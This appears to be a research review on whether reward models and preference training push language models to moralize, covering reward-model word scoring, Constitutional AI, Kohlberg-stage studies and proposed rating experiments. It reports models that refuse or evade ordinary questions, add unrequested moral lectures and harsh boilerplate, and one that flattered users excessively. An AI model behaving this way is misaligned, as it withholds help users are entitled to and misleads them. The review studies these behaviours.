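Real reward models learn from choices between two answers, so the relevant quantities are the differences within each pair. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so it doesn't matter whether questions about robbery attract both more moral words and more careful answers than questions about table manners. The formula is only approximate here because the Bradley-Terry model relates reward gaps to probabilities by a curve instead of a straight line.

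The assumption that a reward model can't detect quality at all is too pessimistic. Suppose instead that it has an imperfect estimate of quality, equal to the true quality plus random error. If words and quality are both measured in standard deviations, r is the correlation between them and e is the variance of the error, then with a at 0 and b at 1:

learned weight = r × e / (1 + e − r²)

With r at 0.3 and no error, the learned weight of moral words is 0. If error makes up half of the variation in the estimate (e = 1), the weight is about 0.16, and if it makes up four-fifths (e = 4), the weight is about 0.24. So a reward model that evaluates arguments more accurately should depend less on moral words, but it will stop using them only if its estimate of quality is perfect or the correlation disappears.

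More pairs of the same kind don't help, because the reward model would just learn the wrong weight for moral words more precisely. A model can learn a feature that doesn't cause raters' choices, as Movva and colleagues note about their own features.

Good answers may contain more moral words in some datasets but not in others. Refusals are a likely source of any correlation, because a chatbot that refuses to help with a crime often explains that the act would be wrong or harmful. Movva and colleagues estimate that in HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests had a win rate 14 points lower than refusals. In LMArena, where members of the public vote on chatbots' answers, refusing lowered the win rate by 31 points. If refusals contain more moral words than other answers, a reward model trained on HH-RLHF would learn to favor those words and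 one trained on LMArena would learn to penalize them, even if raters in both were indifferent to the words themselves.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model whose score is a sum over readable features, each multiplied by a learned weight. One feature, which GPT-4o labeled "ethical considerations", has a positive weight of 0.00071, so the model may favor moral words. A feature for calculations and programming has a weight of 0.00080, and one for harmful advice has −0.00088. These weights don't measure a feature's total influence, which also depends on how strongly an answer activates it.

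The three texts that the researchers show for the feature only weakly support its label. One advises never asking for sensitive information by email, and another invites further questions. Only the third, which suggests discussing how to "promote equality and respect for everyone", contains much moral vocabulary, and it reads like the end of a refusal. The positive weight could therefore come from a preference for moral language, for safe refusals or for ordinary politeness.

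### Scoring every one-word answer

Having a reward model score individual words is a more direct way to study how it treats them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a unit of text that a language model processes, usually a word or part of one. The models' vocabularies contain about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the base model.

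A small reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". Another from the same developer, built on Meta's Llama, scored "freedom" highest and ranked "opportunity" and "loyalty" highly. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence and abuse, while the Llama-based model's lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code.

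Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The researchers think these words appear disproportionately often in the unsafe or rejected answers in the training data. If so, the models learned to give the words themselves low scores, even if raters had objected to the hateful sentences around them. The same mechanism could lead a reward model to treat moral words as a sign of good reasoning and give them high scores. The low scores are probably the best evidence that the mechanism operates on single words, although the researchers inferred the cause and didn't test it by changing the data.

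The scores also depended on whether a word suited the question. Positive words scored higher as answers to "the greatest thing ever" and negative words as answers to "the worst thing ever". So these reward models don't simply favor pleasant words, and a moral term might add little to an answer's score where it doesn't fit the question.

Christian and colleagues found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After controlling for sentiment, the pattern was significant in two of the ten models for "the best thing ever", five for "the greatest" and eight for "the worst". Raters have no obvious reason to prefer common words, but a base model learns to predict text and so assigns them a higher probability. The researchers suggest that some of this tendency carries over into the reward model's scores. If they are right, "wrong" may score better than "iniquitous" partly because it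 is more common.

### Reward models built on Llama and Gemma

In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues tested the base model's influence more systematically. They again used ten leading reward models, some built on Llama and some on Gemma, but asked 54 variations of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They compared how highly the models ranked words from two psychological dictionaries.

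One dictionary covers agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friendship"). In a test of 263 of its words, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did when the question was about the best thing, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. These differences are relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, at 3.7 and 2.3 on average.

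They took 2,040 words from the virtue lists of the other dictionary, the Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0. The table shows which base model's reward models ranked each group of words higher.

| Foundation | Asked for the best thing | Asked for the worst thing |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Fairness | Llama | No significant difference |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
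| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |

Gemma-based models rank care words higher as the best thing and lower as the worst than Llama-based models do, as we would expect if they put more value on care. The results for loyalty, authority and sanctity words are harder to explain this way. Llama-based models rank authority words higher than Gemma-based ones do both as the best thing and as the worst, which can't simply reflect a higher opinion of authority. They seem to score those words highly whatever the question, which is closer to a surface cue than to a value.

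But the study couldn't have found a general preference for moral words, because it compared Llama with Gemma, not moral words with neutral ones. If every reward model added the same bonus for moral vocabulary, the bonus would cancel out of the comparison. The researchers also left out the vice lists, so the results don't cover words of condemnation, such as "harm" and "unjust". Finally, the answers were single words, and results for single words may not carry over to arguments. A reward model might rank "loyalty" highly when asked for the greatest thing ever, but not score a paragraph about a friend who cheated on an exam any higher for including the word.

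### How much of the difference do ratings remove?

The ten public reward models differed in both their training data and their base models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same preferences and settings for both. The difference in agency and communion appeared again. It also appeared in the two base models before any reward training, in the probabilities they assigned to the same words as answers.

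The gap between the two reward models was widest at the start of training on about 77,000 preferences. It narrowed over the first few thousand steps, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through and never closed. The Gemma-based model came to score agency words such as "choice" higher, and the Llama-based model did the same for communion words such as "families". The preferences clearly influenced how the models scored individual words, but didn't fully replace their earlier tendencies.

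The researchers then varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 preferences. More data reduced the gap, and roughly 100,000 preferences seemed necessary to remove most of it. Which of two datasets the preferences came from made little difference. Two other results are less encouraging:

- A reward model built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. Its gap with the Llama-based model persisted at the largest amount of data.
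- A pair of public reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preferences. Their developers had used a method that deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its preferences as well.

A linear reward model suggests why ratings can leave a base model's tendencies in place. In such a model, each preference pair changes a feature's weight in proportion to how much the two answers differ in that feature. If the two answers in every pair have the same density of moral words, the weight of moral words never changes. Real reward models are more complicated, but the same reasoning suggests that inherited tendencies will last longest for features that rarely differ between paired answers. A developer who samples both answers from one model with a steady moral tone may therefore collect many ratings without correcting the base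 model's treatment of moral words.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

No published study appears to have changed only the moral words in an ethical argument and compared a reward model's scores for the two versions. The closest is a Google DeepMind experiment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) measured which kinds of wording went with high rewards for ethical arguments. The experiment used 156 moral dilemmas extracted from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*. A small version of Gemma 4 wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the perspective of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared the answers in pairs for argument quality. These comparisons, combined with a penalty for length, determined the reward.

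The researchers measured features of wording and grammar in each answer and estimated how the reward changed with each feature among answers to the same prompt. Reward rose more with the use of "must" and "should" than with any other feature. An answer that used these words one standard deviation more than the other answers received about 0.12 more reward.

The judge wasn't a reward model trained on human ratings, so the result doesn't show what raters prefer in ethical writing. When the judge compared the quality of human-written arguments from another dataset, it agreed with the human majority on 93 percent of pairs where people strongly preferred one argument, counting only pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders. Its agreement fell to 55 percent, barely better than chance, when people were almost evenly divided, which is when a small bonus for certain words matters most.

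"Must" and "should" are also an imperfect test of moral vocabulary. They often express the normative premise that an ethical argument needs, so a judge that favors them may be favoring complete arguments. They also have non-moral uses. In one of the experiment's answers, "we must move beyond sentimentality" is advice about how to think through the dilemma, not a claim about what people owe each other. And when an answer uses "must" to tell the reader what to do, the judge may have preferred it because it reached a verdict.

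## Whether preference training makes models moralize

Even a small bonus for moral words in a reward model can have a large effect on the language model trained with it, because many possible answers to an ethical question differ mainly in wording, and training favors the ones that score higher. The bonus may be too small to matter when one answer is clearly better than another.

### How training enlarges a small bonus

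The effect follows from the idealized training formula introduced earlier:

trained probability ∝ starting probability × exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a higher β gives reward more weight.

Suppose a model answers an ethical question in only two ways, with a plain version and a moralized version of the same argument, and starts out writing the moralized one 20 percent of the time. The reward model scores the two equally, except for a bonus of 0.3 for the moralized version. With β at 5:

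moralized: 0.2 × exp(5 × 0.3) = 0.2 × 4.48 = 0.90

plain: 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.80

share of moralized answers = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80) = 0.53

A gap of 0.3 means, by the Bradley-Terry formula, that raters prefer the moralized version only 57 percent of the time. Yet training raises that version's share of the model's answers from 20 to 53 percent. The table shows the share after training for other values, with the same starting share of 20 percent.

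| β | Bonus of 0.1 | Bonus of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 29% | 53% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 83% | 1% |

The share doesn't reach 100 percent because training, according to Christian and colleagues, maximizes the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities are from the original ones. With β at 5, a model that always wrote the moralized version would get the full bonus of 0.30 but a divergence penalty of 0.32. A model that stayed at 20 percent would get an average bonus of 0.06 and no penalty. At 53 percent, the average bonus is 0.16 and the penalty is 0.05, which leaves 0.11, more than at any other share.

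The example assumes that the two versions differ in nothing else that the reward model scores. If the reward model also favors a neutral tone, the two preferences could cancel out. The example also assumes that training reaches the best balance, whereas real training only approximates it and developers may stop early. The value of β means little by itself, since doubling every reward and halving β produces the same model. So nobody could convert the extra reward for "must" and "should" in the Google DeepMind experiment into a share of answers without knowing β.

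The original model must also sometimes write moralized answers, because a starting probability of zero stays zero when multiplied. More generally, the effect depends on how much the density of moral words varies across the model's answers. Suppose this density follows a bell curve, and each extra moral word per hundred adds w to the reward. Under the formula, the average density then rises by β × w × the variance of the density. With β at 5, w at 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 words per hundred, the average rises by about 1.1 words per hundred. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it rises by only about 0.1. A model whose use of moral words varied very little would hardly change, even if the reward model gave them a large reward.

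### Overtrained models at Anthropic

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) reported an early case of training that exaggerated a model's moral language. In *Constitutional AI*, they trained a model to avoid harmful answers using feedback from another language model instead of human raters. The model first criticized and revised its own answers to hostile prompts according to written principles, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. It then wrote pairs of answers, and a feedback model chose the less harmful one in each pair, following a principle drawn at random from 16. The researchers trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these choices and about 135,000 human choices about helpfulness, then used it to train the language model.

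When answering harmful prompts, models given too much of this training were "overly harsh" or added "boilerplate language" to most of their answers. The researchers didn't call these models preachy, although the word appears in one of their principles for choosing answers.

One prompt asks whether white people are superior to other races. The model answers no, calls the idea "deeply harmful" and racism "deeply unjust", and says all people deserve "respect and dignity". It ends by assuring the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." By a hand count, 13 of the answer's 98 words are moral words. Some belong there, since a question about racial superiority is hard to answer without words like "equal". But the user hadn't asked for the reassurance, which would fit almost any conversation.

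Moral language could also build up during the revisions. In another example, someone asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model's first revision calls stealing unethical and suggests food banks. Its next critique calls that revision "perfect", but the one after that recommends stronger discouragement. The third revision adds that theft would harm others and the user, and ends with "Please do not commit a crime." The fourth drops that plea and tells the user to always act ethically and respectfully.

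Reward models trained only on human choices gave successive revisions higher average harmlessness scores and lower helpfulness scores. This fits the idea that reward models give higher scores to admonitions, but the later revisions may also have removed some remaining harmful content. Bai and colleagues advise caution because such scores are less reliable at higher values.

The episode is good evidence that training against a reward model can exaggerate moral language, but weak evidence that human raters were responsible, because a language model had judged which responses were less harmful. An older Anthropic model, trained on human choices about both helpfulness and harm, often refused to answer. When asked "Can you trust Asians?", it declined to respond, while a model trained with AI feedback called the question's implied stereotypes "incredibly offensive" and suggested the user might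 seek therapy. Bai and colleagues think the older model became evasive because researchers had simply asked raters to choose the more harmless answer, and a refusal is harmless.

For the comparisons in the 2022 paper, raters were told to prefer harmless answers that explained the harm over evasive ones. Explaining harm usually requires some moral words, so raters can favor moral language because of their instructions, even if they don't prefer it themselves.

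### How Anthropic toned the models down

The researchers rewrote some principles to steer the feedback model away from accusatory answers. One now includes a warning against answers that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive", and another describes the preferred answer as morally aware but not condescending or condemnatory in tone. Only three of the 16 published principles contain such a warning, so about four in five comparisons would have been made without one. Under another principle, the model picks the answer that sounds most like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi, which could easily reward solemn moral language.

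The researchers also limited the probabilities recorded for the feedback model's choices to between 40 and 60 percent. When the model reasoned step by step before choosing, it usually gave one answer a probability near 100 percent. A reward model trained on those unadjusted probabilities would learn to score the two answers far apart, even when one was only slightly less harmful.

The amplification formula shows why this could help. A probability of 60 percent means odds of 1.5 to 1, so with β at 5, training multiplies the odds of the favored answer by 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6. At 80 percent, the odds are 4 to 1 and the multiplier is 4 to the fifth power, or 1,024. Bai and colleagues found that limiting probabilities to 20 to 80 percent improved the results slightly and limiting them to 40 to 60 percent improved them further, while models trained without a limit learned to give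 more extreme answers.

Their evidence that rewriting the principles reduced harshness is only qualitative. They read samples and thought the answers had improved, but didn't report how often the models were harsh before and after the change.

### Lofty answers from 13 models

More recent models also favor high-minded language when asked a moral question. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas and assessed them on a scale from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that moral reasoning develops through six stages. People at stages 1 and 2 reason about punishment and self-interest, those at stages 3 and 4 about social expectations and rules, and those at stages 5 and 6 about abstract principles, such as universal rights.

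In one of the dilemmas, a man named Heinz can't afford a drug he needs to save his dying wife, and people judge whether he may steal it. "He would go to prison" is a stage 1 reason not to steal it. "Stealing is against the law" is closer to stage 4, and "her right to life outweighs the druggist's right to his property" belongs at stage 5 or 6. The scale ranks reasons, so two people can reach opposite verdicts at the same stage.

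A language model assigned each answer to a stage. The human percentages are the approximate norms that Kasat and colleagues used for comparison.

| Stage | Models' answers | Human norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

The models gave stage 5 or 6 answers in 86 percent of cases, compared with about 20 percent for people. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", by which they mean that models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that produces it in people.

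The contrast with people is weaker than it looks because nobody gave the six dilemmas to a human group for this comparison. Kasat and colleagues cite the Moral Machine experiment as a source for the human norm, but that experiment recorded whom people thought a self-driving car should spare, not why, so it can't show which stage they reasoned at.

The prompts may also have encouraged abstract principles. A third of them only asked for an answer, a third asked the model to reason step by step, and a third asked it to respond as a moral philosopher. The average stages were 5.20, 5.48 and 5.61, respectively. These differences weren't statistically significant, and even the prompts that only asked for an answer produced mostly high-stage answers, so the philosopher role can't explain the whole result.

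The study also found that a model's stage barely changed from one dilemma to another. Kasat and colleagues take this as a sign that models recite the same rhetoric whatever the problem. But when nearly every answer is at stage 5 or 6, the stage can't vary much. Two answers at stage 5 can also give different reasons, such as a patient's right to the truth in one case and the value of keeping promises in another.

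### Justifications that don't match the choice

In some models, the stage of the justification didn't match the stage of the chosen action. Kasat and colleagues found the largest gaps in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, which often gave stage 5 or 6 justifications for actions that seemed to fit stage 3 or 4. Across all models, justifications and choices were still fairly strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1).

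A mismatch would be a good sign of empty rhetoric if the justification supported a different action. A model that appealed to the wife's right to life and then advised Heinz to let her die, without explaining why, would be an obvious example. But Kohlberg's scheme doesn't assign stages to actions themselves. Someone can refuse to steal the drug out of fear of prison or because they think property rights should hold for everyone. Matching actions to stages therefore requires assuming which reasons usually go with which choices, and a model that breaks the usual pattern may still be consistent.

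### Did preference training cause the lofty answers?

Kasat and colleagues suggest that the models learned to write this way from preference training, because raters and AI judges reward answers that mention rights, principles and harm. The study's data barely test this explanation, but it is plausible, and the amplification formula shows how even a slight difference in reward could produce the effect.

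The researchers sorted the models into general-purpose models, coding models, and reasoning models, which developers train further to work through problems step by step. Average stage didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.065). This doesn't rule out an effect, especially as the groups were very uneven. Only one of the 13 models, Qwen3-30B Coder, is identifiably a coding model, and it would have 18 of the 234 observations if the data were divided equally among the models.

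More importantly, all three groups had preference training. They also differ in what else their developers trained them to do, so even a clear difference between them wouldn't show that preference training causes lofty answers.

Kasat and colleagues use the coding model as a partial substitute for such a group. They argue that it had less preference training on moral questions, used fewer moral terms and reached lower stages. But its average stage of 5.33 was higher than that of six other models, including GPT-4o (5.22) and Qwen3-32B (5.00), a general-purpose model from the same family. Each model has 18 observations, so moving six answers up one stage would produce the gap between the two Qwen models. A gap that small doesn't show that coding models reason at higher stages, but it also doesn't support the claim that they reason at lower ones.

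The vocabulary finding is more relevant to moralizing than the stages are, but it is hard to interpret because the coding model wrote shorter answers. They averaged 198 words, compared with 241 for general-purpose models and 387 for reasoning models, and longer answers have more room for different moral terms. If the coding model also used fewer moral terms per word, its training could be the cause. But with only one coding model, the effect of less preference training can't be separated from the effect of learning to write code.

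The stages may partly measure wording. Stage 6 is defined by universal principles, so an answer that names a principle is easier to place there than one that makes the same point in ordinary words. "Hiding the diagnosis would violate her dignity" sounds like a higher stage than "she would want to decide for herself how to spend her last months", though the second gives a clearer reason. If preference training rewards naming principles, models will score highly partly because the scale rewards the same thing, as Kasat and colleagues acknowledge.

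The judges could make this worse, since they are also language models with preference training. GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 gave nearly the same average stages, between 5.35 and 5.47. This agreement rules out a single outlier among the judges, but all three could share a bias. Models with denser and more complex prose also tended to get higher stages, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.55. The judges may have scored the prose style itself more highly, or models capable of subtler reasoning may also write more densely. The study has no human scores for the same answers, which would be a useful check.

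Models may also learn to moralize from the text they are trained on before any preference training. Philosophers and psychologists have discussed the Heinz dilemma and the trolley problem for decades, often in terms of rights and duties, and a model could pick up this language just by learning to predict text. Christian and colleagues found that some preferences among value-laden words were already present before preference training. To show that preference training adds to the effect, a researcher would have to compare the same model before and after it.

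### Rules against lecturing

Users also put pressure on developers to make models moralize less. People often dislike unsolicited moral judgment, especially of themselves, and training amplifies a dislike just as it amplifies a preference. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.3 for the moralized version would reduce its share from 20 percent to 5 percent.

Developers also write rules that discourage lecturing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, explains that the company makes as many rules as possible easy to override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains why the company doesn't want models to act on their own view of what is good for society.

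On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people decide and act for themselves, and taking care. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that models need to understand human values to use good judgment where instructions run out. That could give a model more occasions to comment on morality, but the new Spec also limits how it may use that judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". For example, the model may tell a user who is about to send an angry email that they might regret it, but the user decides whether to send it.

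Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired much of the Model Spec's detailed style guidance and added defaults on supporting human agency and following social norms. According to the Spec's change log, as described in Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), style should now depend more on users' preferences. Users who find moral words like "dignity" pompous should therefore see fewer of them, while users who like them may see more, whether or not the words improve the argument.

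Mowshowitz objects to retiring the guidance because it included "kindness" and "love humanity", which he regards as more than matters of style. If he is right, retiring it may affect how models treat people as well as how they write. A model could follow either instruction by helping someone patiently, without using affectionate or moral words, so removing these instructions wouldn't necessarily make its answers less moralizing.

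Anthropic's rules have changed a great deal since the 16 principles of 2022, which Bai and colleagues chose in what they called a "fairly ad hoc manner". The company now trains its Claude models using a long document called Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. That emphasis might discourage preaching, because people of good character don't usually lecture others. But it might also encourage moral vocabulary, if the model learns the language of virtue along with the conduct.

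Anthropic accepts that Claude may fall short of its constitution, and OpenAI still states in the new Spec that its deployed models don't fully reflect it. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behavior, such as GPT-4o's excessive flattery after an April 2025 update. The rules are therefore good evidence that developers want to avoid paternalism, but much weaker evidence of how often their models lecture.

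### Fewer lectures, more moral words

To "moralize" can mean to pass judgment that nobody asked for or to use more moral language than an argument needs. Training can affect the two differently, so training a model not to lecture can reduce unrequested judgment without making its ethical writing plainer.

Suppose a user asks for help with a letter resigning from a job without notice. A model that avoids lecturing writes the letter. The user then asks whether it is wrong to quit without notice, and the model replies, "Quitting without notice betrays your colleagues' trust and disregards your duty to treat them with fairness and respect." The reply isn't paternalistic, since the user asked for a moral judgment, but it hardly explains how quitting would affect anyone. A plainer answer might point out that colleagues would have to cover the user's shifts immediately, that waiting two weeks would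 be only a small inconvenience to the user, and that people ought to spare others trouble when they can do so easily.

When two answers both condemn quitting, a rule against unwanted judgment doesn't favor the plainer one. A rule against preachy wording might, but only if the person or model applying it notices the wording. Someone comparing the answers could see "duty" and "respect" as signs of a serious answer to a serious question. A reward model could learn to penalize moral comments in answers to practical requests and to reward moral words in answers to ethical questions.

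In a hypothetical case, nine in ten requests are practical and one in ten is ethical, and 20 percent of the answers to each kind moralize before training. The reward model subtracts 0.5 for moralizing in answers to practical requests and adds 0.3 for it in answers to ethical ones. With β at 5, the moralized share falls to 2 percent for practical requests and rises to 53 percent for ethical ones. Across all requests it falls from 20 percent to 7, so most users would notice that the model lectures less, but those who asked about ethics would get moralized answers more than twice as often.

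## How to test for the effect

None of the studies described so far changed only the moral words in an ethical argument and asked people to rate both versions. Such an experiment is feasible, since researchers have already run similar ones on emotion, jargon and the phrase "rather than". People, reward models and LLM judges (language models that score or compare answers in place of people) would rate plain and moralized arguments.

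### Writing the arguments

A researcher could start with about 60 short ethical arguments on different questions, with verdicts on both sides, and write a flawed version of each. In the landlord argument, changing "ought to do so" to "tends to do so" breaks the inference without changing the length. The researcher would then write the complete and flawed versions in both plain and moralized wording, making four versions of each argument. The scores in this table are invented.

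| Argument | Plain wording | Moralized wording | Gain from moral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6.5 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Flawed | 5.0 | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| Cost of the flaw | 1.5 | 1.1 | |

Here moral words raise the score by 0.5 points on average and the flaw lowers it by 1.3, so the effect of the words is a little more than a third the size of the flaw's. The words also raise the flawed argument's score more than the complete one's, perhaps because they make the flaw harder to notice. Without the flawed versions, it would be hard to tell whether half a point is a large effect.

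The comparison depends on which flaw the researcher chooses. Many readers of the landlord argument will supply the missing premise themselves, so this flaw may barely lower their ratings, and the effect of moral words would then look large by comparison. The researcher should test the flaws on a separate group first and include some that are easier to see, such as treating an irrelevant detail as important.

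Scenarios with irrelevant details would also produce real differences in quality. Kilov and colleagues' favorable results for language models come from their first experiment, which used published scenarios. For their second, they wrote new scenarios that mixed morally relevant features with irrelevant details, and several models were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features.

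Each argument also needs a third wording, with neutral additions that make it as long as the moralized one. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used this kind of control in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* to test whether reward models give higher scores to sentences with clauses that begin with "rather than". They took sentences from research papers and had four reward models score each one with and without the clause. Since deleting a clause shortens the sentence, they also had Claude Opus 5.5 write a replacement clause that contained no contrast and matched the original's length to within one word. They also rated how positive each version sounded so they could hold that constant. The reward models gave higher scores to the sentences with the "rather than" clause.

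For the landlord argument, a neutral addition might be that the landlord lived upstairs. Calling the tenant left-handed would be a worse choice, because raters could mark the argument down for the odd detail, which would make the moralized version look better by comparison. If the budget allows, the researcher should also separate moral words from emotional ones, since "heartless" is both. "Breached his duty" is moral but fairly unemotional, and "terrifying gas leak" is emotional without judging anyone.

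### Checking that the argument stayed the same

Ethicists should confirm that an argument's premises and inference are the same in both versions. Each ethicist could read one version, without being told the purpose of the study, and list its premises and conclusion. Someone who sees only the lists would then judge whether they match. If an ethicist who reads "innocent tenant" lists "the tenant did nothing to cause the leak" as a premise, the researcher should either drop the word "innocent" or add that claim to the plain version. Including a few pairs in which a premise has changed would show whether this procedure catches such changes.

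A separate group of raters should confirm that the moralized versions sound more moral. In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness*, Chen and Eger asked their raters which text evoked stronger emotions, and the answers showed that GPT-4o had changed the emotion as intended. Without this check, a finding of no effect may only mean that the moral words were too weak.

### Collecting the ratings

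Some raters should score one version of each argument without seeing the others. Other raters should choose between the plain and moralized versions of the same argument, in random order and mixed with unrelated pairs. Chen and Eger had good reason to avoid direct comparisons, but such comparisons are closer to the data that reward models learn from. If moral words raise an argument's score when it is rated alone but don't help it in direct comparisons, raters may dislike the words once they notice them.

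Raters should also give separate scores for the five parts of moral reasoning that Kilov and colleagues distinguished. The score for noticing missing information is especially useful. If both versions mention the same missing information but raters still score the moralized one higher on this part, a good general impression of that version has probably influenced their scores.

Careless raters would hide a real effect. Chen and Eger put three attention checks into their survey and excluded the 38 percent of crowdworkers who failed at least two. Zamaraeva and colleagues repeated some items without telling the raters, to see whether they gave the same answer. They also recorded their main predictions before running the tests. But the two raters who judged whether uses of "rather than" were annoying were themselves authors, and they expected recent uses to annoy them more. A study of moral words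 should use raters with no stake in the result.

Raters may also not tire of a stylistic habit after reading only one pair of answers. The two annotators in Zamaraeva and colleagues' study found about one in ten uses of "rather than" annoying in papers from 2026, and they seldom agreed on which ones. Yet about half of those papers contained at least one use that annoyed each of them. The researchers suggest that people comparing pairs of answers can favor a phrase that would annoy them over a whole text. The same could happen with "dignity", so one group of raters should read ten answers in the same style before judging them.

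### How many judgments

Suppose that raters prefer the moralized version 55 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a study needs about 783 independent judgments. The formula, with p as the true preference, is:

judgments = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

| True preference for moralized version | Independent judgments needed |
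|---|---|
| 52% | About 4,900 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |

A 55 percent preference is worth detecting because training can enlarge it. Under the idealized training formula with β = 5, this preference would multiply the odds of a moralized answer by about 2.7.

These numbers are for direct comparisons. If raters instead compare each version with the same third answer, as in Chen and Eger's design, detecting a rise from 50 to 55 percent takes about 1,565 judgments of each version.

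Judgments from the same rater aren't independent, because someone who dislikes preaching will tend to choose the plain version. A common correction multiplies the required number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the required number rises from 783 to about 1,488.

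Having too few arguments is a worse problem, since adding raters can't fix it. Suppose the preference for moral wording varies between arguments with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 20 arguments, the average would have a standard error of at least 2.2 points, however many people took part. Detecting a 5-point effect with 80 percent power requires a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the study would need at least 32 arguments. With 60 arguments, it would need roughly 1,600 judgments, before any correction for repeated raters.

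Kilov and colleagues planned their first experiment around a larger difference. They assumed that the best system would beat the worst about 60 percent of the time, and calculated that eight judgments of each pair of systems on each of 12 scenarios, or 2,016 judgments in total, would give 85.6 percent power. They recruited more people than they needed. On average, 72 percent of raters chose the majority's answer, but coin flips would produce about 61 percent with about 12 raters per comparison. Agreement should be even lower in a study of moral wording, where the two versions are more alike.

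Reward models are much cheaper to test. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so the only random variation comes from the choice of arguments, and a researcher can test thousands of them.

### What else a rewrite changes

If the test used thousands of arguments, a language model would have to write the versions, and its smoother prose could cause part of any rise in their scores.

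Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed rewriting the text twice. To study moral wording in this way, a researcher would take an answer that contains moral words, have a language model rewrite it in plain language, and then have the model put moral words back into the rewrite. The comparison is between the two rewrites, and the original isn't used. Both have been through the language model, so both should have its polish. For answers that start out moralized:

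effect = average of [reward(second rewrite, moralized) − reward(first rewrite, plain)]

For answers that start out plain, the order is reversed:

effect = average of [reward(first rewrite, moralized) − reward(second rewrite, plain)]

A test can estimate both what moral words contribute to answers that already have them and what a plain answer would gain by adding them. These two effects can differ. The overall effect is their average, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

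In their own example, Reber and colleagues tested whether beginning a movie review with a vowel changed the reward a model gave it, which it presumably shouldn't. They deliberately added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. One such review had a reward of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. But when GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero.

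Across the whole dataset, the error from a single rewrite grew as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero. They ran a second test with a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative, whose output shouldn't depend on length. As they made the positive reviews in the sample longer and the negative ones shorter, comparing long and short reviews gave an increasingly wrong answer. The estimate from single rewrites also drifted, unlike the one from double rewrites.

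For real reward models, the method also gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than a simple comparison of answers with and without each feature, and a larger estimate for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known preference of reward models for long answers may be mostly an artifact of simple comparisons. The apparent effect of moral words could be a similar artifact if answers that contain them also tend to be better written. The test is cheap, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

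### Where rewriting twice fails

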